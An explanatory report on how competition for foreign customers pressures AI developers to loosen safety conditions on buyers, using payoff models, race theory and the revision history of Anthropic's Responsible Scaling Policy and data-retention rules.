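# How commercial pressure from export markets affects AI developers' safety commitments

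## What safety conditions on foreign customers are and how they are enforced

Companies that build advanced AI systems sell them around the world under safety conditions, which set who may buy a system, what the buyer may do with it, or which safeguards the buyer must leave running. These conditions cost the seller money, because some customers fail them and foreign customers who dislike them can often buy from a rival, perhaps a Chinese one whose models anyone can download. Few countries can build the most capable models themselves, as OpenAI notes in describing its work with governments, so most of the world has to buy them from abroad. Whether sellers keep their conditions when foreign customers push back therefore affects how safely much of the world uses AI.

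In late 2026 three American companies lead the sale of closed models, which customers use over the internet but cannot download: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Amazon, Microsoft and Google also resell models through their cloud businesses. The main Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Outside these two countries, only France's Mistral is regularly described as "near-frontier", the National Law Review found in July 2026. The buyers include individuals, banks, software firms that build products on the models, and governments. Some governments want sovereign AI, which the state controls or hosts itself. Others want help with security, and by July 2026 OpenAI had set up cyber-defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several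 European states. Foreign customers account for a larger share of use than of revenue. The United States supplied nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), yet nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the country, Anthropic reported in September 2025.

### Types of condition

Conditions on who may buy usually start from a list of countries. OpenAI publishes the places where it supports access to its models and may block accounts that connect from anywhere else. Since announcing the rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic has also refused to serve companies controlled by owners in places such as China, wherever those companies operate.

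Sellers set conditions on use in a usage policy, a published list of forbidden uses that binds customers by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits customers from using Claude to track people's movements or communications without their consent.

The remaining type of condition requires safeguards to stay on. When Anthropic judges that a model is a large step up in dangerous ability, it keeps users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days by default, so that automated systems can look for misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* rules apply this requirement on every cloud platform that offers the model.

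All of these conditions are defaults, and the sellers reserve the right to make exceptions. Anthropic may write different use restrictions into a contract with a government if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, and it runs programmes that give vetted security and life-science customers looser filters. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow the company to grant exceptions to individual partners and require its approval before anyone uses its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement.

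A safety condition binds the customer, while a safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will limit the risks of its AI systems. Many of these promises concern the developer's own training and release decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, sets out how the company assesses the risk that people lose control of a model, during development and after release, and customers don't have to agree to these assessments.

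Pressure to loosen the conditions on customers can still affect a developer's own safety commitments. Before releasing an advanced model, OpenAI reviews whether its safeguards are sufficient. Some safeguards exist only as conditions that customers must accept. If customers get those weakened, the developer must either hold the model back or release it with weaker safeguards than it promised. A government that insists on running a model in its own data centre gives the developer the same choice, because a model safe enough to offer from the developer's servers may not be safe enough to install on someone else's.

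### What the seller can enforce

How much a condition is worth depends on where the model runs.

| Form of supply | Who can monitor use | Who can switch the system off | What a breach costs the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's own servers | The seller | The seller | Access, plus the bill for some lawsuits |
| Cloud reseller | The reseller, with filters from the developer | The reseller, or the developer by withdrawing the model | Access to the model, possibly to the reseller's whole AI service |
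| Hosted by the customer's government | Mainly the host | Depends on who controls the weights and the updates | Support and future models |
| Downloadable weights | Only the user | Only the user | Little or nothing |

A seller that runs the model itself is in the strongest position to enforce its conditions. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer must answer reasonable requests for information, including checks on its identity and its use of Claude. If Anthropic reasonably believes that the customer or the customer's own users have broken the usage policy, it can suspend access and owes nothing for the resulting losses. Ending the contract for a breach takes 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach. The terms contain no fine, but if a third party sues over a use that broke the policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, without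 the usual cap on damages of a year's fees. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK arbitrate disputes in Dublin, and all others do so in San Francisco. Suspension is the strongest of these penalties for a company that has built its product around Claude, because it could stop that company's business, but it will have little effect on a company that can send the same requests to a rival's model.

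A seller that runs the servers can enforce its conditions, even against a government, but it may not know what a customer is doing on them until outsiders report it. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had already carried out one review and found no breach of its terms (Microsoft, 2025). After the report, a second review found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's account, and Microsoft withdrew cloud storage and AI services. According to CTech, the investigators worked from contracts, financial statements and internal correspondence, without direct access to the unit's data. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not explain how it would keep the work from moving to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and an Israeli official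 said the cut-off did no operational damage.

Resale through a cloud company puts another firm between the developer and the customer. This is a large part of the trade: cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The buyer may still have to accept the model maker's own terms, as AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* makes clear (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is its service for renting models). Who does the watching is less settled. Before June 2026, according to an older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon ran automated checks and stored no prompts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month, Amazon blocked the model for any customer who had not agreed to let it share their data with Anthropic, as AWS's *Data retention* explains.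 By the autumn that had changed again. In a later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, on the site for its European cloud, Amazon keeps the data for up to 30 days, its own staff may review flagged requests, and Anthropic receives none of it. (Terms can vary by region, so this is not a perfect before-and-after comparison.)

Anthropic's real-time classifiers, the automated filters that check requests as they arrive, still run on every cloud. But at least under this version of the terms, a reseller that earns money from the sale is now responsible for looking more closely at suspicious customers. Reuters estimated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar they sold for Anthropic in 2025.

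Sellers can see even less of how their systems are used when a government hosts them. Through OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI (2025) offers governments local data centres and customised versions of ChatGPT, and says that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval. It also promises a risk evaluation before each new model deployment, and warns that some models may be too risky for some sites. These promises mostly guard against theft of the model and do much less to prevent misuse by the host. Microsoft has said that it cannot see how customers use software on their own servers, and that it had no view of the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. The seller's remaining leverage is the host's need for support, chips and the next model. An issue brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found that the sovereignty packages of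 Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI often rearrange a country's dependence on these companies without ending it.

A developer cannot cut off a customer who has downloaded a model's weights by closing an account. OpenAI, which releases both open-weight and closed models, recommends the open-weight ones to governments whose data cannot leave the country, and these are among the customers least able to accept outside monitoring. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but the developer would have to discover the breach and sue. Developers often set no such restrictions. Z.ai, for example, released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Any safeguard has to be in the model when it is released, and a skilled user can train it out.

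Foreign buyers have a reason to prefer the forms of supply that sellers control least, because the connection that lets a developer enforce its conditions also lets the developer's government cut the customer off. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models. Governments such as France's or India's can therefore see a safeguard that an American company operates remotely as a threat to their access.

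### How foreign markets press on a seller

The most direct pressure is the loss of customers who go to another supplier when they meet a refusal or an unwelcome condition, a move called substitution. ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* reports that Anthropic warned investors that customers could turn to cheaper or open-source models. Many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract, and five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers that large can exert pressure just by mentioning that they might leave. They also have alternatives, since in mid-2026 Chinese models already handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a major service for routing requests between models.

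Governments can also retaliate. A state that objects to a condition can respond with tariffs, fees, bans or cancelled contracts, and it can target parts of the seller's business unrelated to the dispute. This could cost the seller far more than losing one customer. A seller's own government can use similar measures. In February 2026, the US president directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Such domestic pressure is not an effect of export markets.

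State export support is harder to classify because the sales are foreign but the seller's own government influences who gets them. Governments help their companies win foreign deals with finance, diplomacy and official endorsement, and a seller whose conditions do not suit the government's plans may lose its place to a less demanding competitor. OpenAI coordinates its country partnerships with the US government, so official goodwill has commercial value.

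Finally, other people write the laws and technical standards that determine what a product must do before a customer can buy it. If these require less than a seller's own conditions, buyers can dismiss the extra demands as unnecessary. Laws and standards can also make a seller's conditions stricter. The EU's AI Act bans certain practices, and OpenAI tells customers in the EU not to use its services for them. OpenAI's worldwide usage policy also bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical and safety reasons. This closely matches the European law, so the EU market seems to have tightened OpenAI's rules for customers everywhere.

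### What counts as erosion

A seller can weaken a condition by deleting it, narrowing it, waiving it for particular customers, or leaving it in the contract but no longer enforcing it. The first two are the easiest for outsiders to see because usage policies are public. OpenAI's log of changes to its policy records both loosening and tightening. In 2022 the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications, and in October 2026 it announced approval requirements for national-security customers and for businesses that pass on direct access to its models. Waivers are harder to see because most are in private contracts, and lax enforcement may stay hidden until an outsider such as The Guardian finds a breach.

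Visible changes to a developer's rules or filters can mislead readers about whether its safety conditions have loosened. When Anthropic rewrote its rules on law enforcement in 2025, it said that the new wording allowed and prohibited the same things as the old. In September 2026 it announced that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity work roughly 60% less often per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Readers cannot tell from these percentages alone whether the filters became better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones or the company loosened them to please customers.

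The 30-day retention rule is the best test case so far because its history is unusually well documented. When Anthropic introduced the rule in June 2026, it warned that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as the Bloomberg journalist Rachel Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Customers complained, and in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, OpenAI announced an option to retain no data. Less than a month later, Anthropic announced a replacement for its rule. Under the new system, which began rolling out on November 23, customers can keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data and alerts both Anthropic and the customer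 to anything suspicious, but Anthropic cannot read the data that triggered the alert.

The permanent design narrows the safety condition but doesn't remove it, because it keeps the automated detection and gives up only Anthropic's ability to investigate. The interim arrangement is harder to defend, because it waives a safeguard that is necessary by Anthropic's own reasoning. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no retention, yet Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse.

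Commercial pressure very probably drove the change, but it is less clear that the pressure came from abroad. The customers that Anthropic says shaped the design are largely American, including the biggest US banks. The competitor that moved first was also American, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Better evidence of export pressure would be a seller relaxing a condition abroad while keeping it at home, or dropping it soon after a foreign buyer refused to sign.

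## What theory predicts when one seller keeps conditions and another does not

Suppose two companies sell equally good AI models to the same foreign customers. Both require customers to accept monitoring for misuse, which the customers dislike. If both companies keep this condition, each earns $45 million a year (all figures here are invented). If both drop it, some customers who had held back start buying, and each company earns $50 million. If only one drops it, most customers move to that company, which earns $80 million while the other earns $10 million.

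Two companies that care only about sales will both drop the condition, because each earns more without it whatever the other does. Both also earn more when neither has the condition than when both keep it. The losers are outsiders, such as people whom a customer can now spy on. If the companies also lose when harm occurs, through lawsuits, new regulation or a bad conscience, their best choice depends on how the harm comes about.

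Harm may add up, with each company that drops the condition allowing some extra misuse that costs each of the two companies 20. Or one lax seller may be enough to cause the full harm, because everyone with bad intentions goes to that seller. Each company then loses 40 as soon as either drops the condition.

| What the companies do | Sales alone | Harm adds up | One lax seller is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
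| Both keep the condition | 45 / 45 | 45 / 45 | 45 / 45 |
| One drops it / the other keeps it | 80 / 10 | 60 / −10 | 40 / −30 |
| Both drop it | 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

Where harm adds up, a company whose rival keeps the condition gets 60 by dropping it and 45 by keeping it. If the rival has dropped it, the company gets 10 by dropping it too and −10 by keeping it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by dropping the condition whatever its rival does, so both drop it and get 10 each, although they would get 45 each if both kept it.

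When one lax seller is enough, a company that drops the condition first gets only 40, so neither wants to go first. But once one company has dropped it, the other gets 10 if it follows and −30 if it keeps the condition. This is an assurance game, in which both companies will keep the condition if each is confident enough that the other will.

To keep the condition, a company needs to be very sure that its rival will too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyses careful AI development as a game of this general kind. In that analysis, a company should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given the probability p that its rival will cooperate too. Here 45p − 30(1 − p) must exceed 40p + 10(1 − p), so p must be above eight-ninths, or about 89%. A company that is only 80% sure its rival will keep the condition will drop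 it, even though it would prefer that both kept it.

Besides trust, Askell and colleagues list four things that make cooperation easier: a larger gain from joint restraint, a larger loss when nobody holds back, a smaller gain from cheating, and a smaller loss from being cheated. Reducing that last loss can matter a lot. If a company that held back alone ended the year with 0 instead of −30, it would need to be only 67% sure that its rival would hold back too.

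### The replacement argument

A seller under pressure can defend giving way by arguing that a customer it refuses will buy from a competitor instead, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, so refusing costs the seller money and protects nobody. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, applies similar reasoning to whole countries. It warns that when Washington cuts off access to American models, foreign governments and businesses will look for alternatives, and the most available ones are Chinese and open source. Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, already build on the Chinese model Qwen.

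These cases show that governments can find another supplier. They are weaker evidence that governments would switch because of safety conditions, since a limit on one kind of use gives a customer much less reason to leave than the threat of a sudden, total cutoff.

In the example, the replacement argument is completely right only when the rival has already dropped its condition and one lax seller is enough to cause the full harm. Holding out then costs the seller 40 and prevents no harm. If each lax seller adds to the harm, holding out against a lax rival costs the seller 20 but halves the harm. If the rival still keeps its condition, the argument fails in both versions, because the seller who drops first causes the harm.

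A seller can argue that a refused customer will just buy elsewhere only if a rival is willing to serve that customer and the rival's product is good enough for the harmful purpose. A free open-weight model may be adequate for a police force that wants to sort through intercepted messages, but it may not be for a group that needs the most capable hacking model on the market. Refusing that group could delay it until open models catch up.

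The argument can also be self-fulfilling. In the assurance game, if two sellers each believe the other is about to drop its conditions, both will drop them, and each can then cite the other's decision as proof.

### Whether safety pays

The opposite argument is that a company that is careful about safety wins customers, because businesses and governments want suppliers they can trust. Its rivals then have to copy it to win those customers back. Supporters call this a "race to the top".

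Askell and colleagues give economic reasons for this hope. Customers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safer one, while accidents damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits and regulation. Suppose the total benefit of keeping the condition is v. In the version of the example where harm adds up, a seller whose rival keeps the condition now gets 45 + v by keeping it and 60 by dropping it, so keeping it is at least as good once v reaches 15. If the rival has dropped the condition, v has to reach 20.

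When v is between 15 and 20, it matters who moves first. If v is 17 and neither company has the condition, each gets 10. A company that introduces it alone falls to 7. Its rival then gets 60 but would get 62 by copying, which would also raise the first company to 62. A company willing to take a small loss for a while can therefore lead its rival to adopt the condition too. But if one seller without the condition is enough to cause the full harm, a company that goes first loses money unless v is at least 40.

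This only works if a company keeps v after its rivals adopt the same condition. Some of a careful company's reputation may come from the contrast with careless rivals, and that part would disappear if they improved. If all of v depends on this contrast and v is above 20, one company keeps the condition and serves the customers who value it, while the other stays lax and serves everybody else, so there is no race in either direction.

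It is also unclear who would pay for v. A bank will pay for a model that protects its data or gives its clients sound advice, but a safety condition is harder to sell because it mostly protects other people from the customer. The customers who complained about Anthropic's 30-day retention rule were objecting to that kind of protection. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to third parties, and doubt that most buyers can judge the safety of a complex model.

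Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more mixed conclusion by modelling one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. These firms bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may spend too little, because it cannot charge its customers for all the value its safety work creates. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the developer's own precautions matter most. The race to the top therefore looks more plausible for the everyday reliability of products built on a model than for the conditions developers set on dangerous uses.

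An importing country that cannot regulate a foreign developer might try to fill the gap with rules for its local firms, but these could make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a theoretical model to show that a weak safety standard that applies only to firms adapting a general-purpose model can leave the final products less safe than no standard at all. Tsoy, who models competition and bargaining in more detail, does not find this effect.

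### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers, including Anthropic, have made competitor-contingent commitments, which apply only if rivals take comparable precautions or only while the company is ahead of them. OpenAI made a related promise in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quote, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

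The argument for such promises is that an unconditional one lets the least careful company take the market. A conditional promise limits what the careful company can lose and gives rivals a reason to be careful too. Both points hold in the example. Where one lax seller is enough to cause the harm, a company that can quickly match its rival gets 45 or 10 and avoids the −30 it feared. Where harm adds up, a company that drops the condition gets 60 instead of 45 until its rival responds, and 10 a year after that. If the response takes a year, the company gains 15 once and loses 35 in every later year. Only a company that badly needs money now, or expects its rival not to respond, would do this.

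A company that promises to keep a condition as long as its rivals do might well break that promise without being caught. Its waivers may be private, and as Askell and colleagues point out, it may not be clear whether a company is living up to an agreement. The promise is also only as strong as the least careful rival it refers to. If "rivals" includes a developer that gives its weights away without restrictions, the company is free to drop the condition from the start. When a company does drop a condition because a rival has, outsiders bear the harm, and where each seller's harm adds to the other's, matching the rival doubles the damage.

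Companies could write clearer promises by agreeing on terms together, though competition law limits how far they can go. The leader could also offer its competitor something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the competitor that is behind gives up one line of technology in exchange for some of the leader's know-how in other areas. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it.

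### What models of AI races add

Most formal work on this subject models a race to build a powerful system first. Competition for foreign customers is different because those customers can split their business between sellers and change their minds next year. The race models are still useful because they show what makes competitors cut safety.

The best-known early model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 (a team does not mind a rival's success) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

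A team that slightly lowers its safety level, s, raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. Lower safety also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, and each of n equal teams wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80% of the time. If e is halved, two teams take no risks.

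µ, perhaps the most interesting of these quantities for a seller, measures how much ability counts compared with cutting corners. A company has little to gain by loosening its conditions if customers choose it mainly because its model is better than any other, but a lot to gain if its product is much the same as everyone else's.

More recent work also suggests that extra competitors make things worse. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. These figures follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because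 its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan leaves income from customers out of the labs' final payoff, so the model isolates the race and does not include export pressure.

A competitor slightly behind the leader can create more danger than one that has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, holds off unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close gambles on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The same could be true of exports, where lenient terms may be the easiest way for a company just behind the leaders to win foreign customers.

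The models differ on whether a race is safer when rivals know more. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues (2013), the risk of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds when teams learn their own abilities, or everyone's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that it is safer for rivals to know each other's abilities than for each to know only its own, except when a small lead almost decides the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. The results differ partly because the teams in the Armstrong model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to punish a cheat. Sellers of AI deal with the same rivals year after year, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for them.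 Secret waivers damage restraint in the same way as hidden progress.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that two profit-seeking firms will race when the shared danger is low and hold back, without any government telling them to, when it is high. In between, they may do either. The two-seller example follows the same pattern when the harm from lax sellers adds up. If each lax seller costs both companies less than 35, they drop the condition. Above 40 they keep it, and between 35 and 40 each does what it expects the other to do.

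This suggests that export pressure should first weaken the safety conditions that sellers lose little by dropping, such as a rule against tracking dissidents. Dissidents can do little to a company in another country unless a newspaper takes up their case. Sellers have a strong reason of their own to keep a rule against helping to build biological weapons, because it guards against a disaster that could ruin the whole industry.

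There isn't much direct evidence that competition has the effects these models predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, is cautious about them. Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may" fall behind, and that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less careful competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

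Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe. On average, the experts estimated a 17% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. These are opinions about racing in general, and the survey has no separate figure for lost foreign sales.

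### How long the advantage lasts

Governments also use a version of the replacement argument, claiming that if they regulate AI and their rivals do not, their rivals will win. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that a country gains very little by giving up rules. Deregulation makes sense only if the lead lasts, if the rules were slowing companies down, and if the security gained by arriving first outweighs the vulnerability created by rushing. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, and the evidence is clearest on the first. On one popular chatbot ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment.

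The objection applies to sellers as well. A company that drops a safety condition gets its 60 only until its rival does the same, which could take only weeks, since changing a contract is much easier than catching up in research. After that, both get 10, and neither will want to restore the condition alone.

The best reply is that customers may stay after the advantage that attracted them has gone. Abiri acknowledges that supporters of deregulation point to the cost of replacing a model once it is part of a platform people use every day. A company that wins a country's ministries as customers during a few months of easier terms could keep them for years, which would make the short-lived advantage worth having.

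The strength of this reply depends on the customer. A software firm that has no long-term contract and reaches its models through a routing service can switch with little effort, so easier terms are unlikely to win much loyalty from it. A government that has built its own data centre around one supplier would find switching much harder. The temptation to relax conditions should therefore be strongest in sovereign AI deals, where the seller also has the least control over what happens afterwards.

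### What the models leave out

The example allows a company only to keep its condition or drop it for everyone, but real sellers have thousands of customers and can treat them differently. A company can keep the published rule and waive it for the few buyers who matter most, which brings in much of the extra money it would make by dropping the rule entirely. Theory that assumes one choice for all customers will tend to miss this kind of erosion.

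Products also differ more than the example assumes. In the example, nearly all customers leave the company that keeps its condition. Suppose instead that the AI models differ enough for the careful company to keep sales of 35 while the lax one earns 55. Where harm adds up, the lax company then ends up with 35, less than the 45 it would get by keeping the condition. A company facing a lax rival gets 15 by holding out and 10 by giving in. The dilemma disappears, and both companies keep the condition even if v is zero. The result therefore depends heavily on how many customers would actually leave, and none of these theoretical models provides that number.

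Most of these models also make the competitors identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race between the United States and China, has two identical players whose safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate that neither can change. The paper lists this as a limitation, along with the absence of private companies and smaller states. Economists build models with many trading countries for other purposes. *AI Meets Trade*, for example, estimates how much AI will raise incomes in the OECD and G20 countries.

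Governments are the largest omission, because they can change the payoffs directly. If a foreign government answers a safety condition with tariffs that cost the seller 25, the v the seller needs against a careful rival rises from 15 to 40. A government can also favour its own companies with subsidies or export controls. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) finds that such policies appear to help the countries that already have the largest technology firms. A seller with that kind of support can afford to lose some foreign customers over a safety condition, provided its own government wants the condition kept.

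## How written safety commitments have changed and how well companies keep them

Many AI developers publish policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks, and outsiders can compare each version with the last. Anthropic has the longest record because it published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It had issued nine versions by July 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

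The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the higher the level Anthropic had to reach before going further. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

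Anthropic loosened some details of its safety policy before it changed the main promise. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. It had recently missed the three-month deadline by three days, one of four small lapses it reported from the policy's first year. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its third level of safeguards for a model, it stopped requiring that level to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at that level came from outsiders tricking the model into helping them. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed both requirements around the time it either had trouble meeting them or first had to meet them.

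On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic cited a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the replacement argument applied to building models instead of selling them. Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before ever having to pause under it.

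Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not call them safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" in the United States. It also doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

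These reasons do not include foreign customers. The closest Anthropic comes to the subject is asking countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a point about the race to build better models.

The rewritten policy keeps most of the safeguards that customers notice. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its existing protections whatever its rivals do. These protections are meant to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and they include filters on requests and vetting of customers who want looser filters. A designated officer must also review major contracts for consistency with the policy. These measures do not rule out private waivers for large foreign customers.

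### What remains, and when it applies

Appendix A of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still contains some commitments to delay a model, but they depend on competitors. The appendix covers three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
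| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither commitment applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, because Anthropic is not far enough ahead for the first and the competitor's carelessness rules out the second. Neither applies when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are, and it concedes that it will often lack this information. A close race with at least one careless or secretive developer is the most likely situation, and the one in which outsiders would most want someone to slow down.

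Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it stated in version 3.1. In November 2026 it delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

The first two scenarios also depend on the meaning of "highly capable". Anthropic ties the term to a threshold for automated research. It would reach this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress, fitting two years' progress into one. For example, if models would normally gain the equivalent of nine times as much computing power in a year, they would have to gain about 81 times as much to meet the second condition.

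Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In July it settled an open question, making the threshold harder to reach. AI does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing down, however slow progress would have been without it. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after the new wording took effect. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic publicly reported an acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private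 version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that any existing model had met the threshold. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the definition to avoid triggering it. But the announcement will require a delay only if the evidence about competitors also fits one of the first two scenarios. Zinner also points out that outsiders have not seen enough of Anthropic's forecasts to check its judgement.

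Version 3.4 was still in force in mid-November. Anthropic is considering another update to preserve human control over how it develops its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read blogger on AI, argues that people had relied on Anthropic's old promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments later. He does give Anthropic credit for announcing the policy change before it had to act on it. In a second post, he describes the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes.

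Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the rewrite, replies that the company could always revise the policy. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to keep them.

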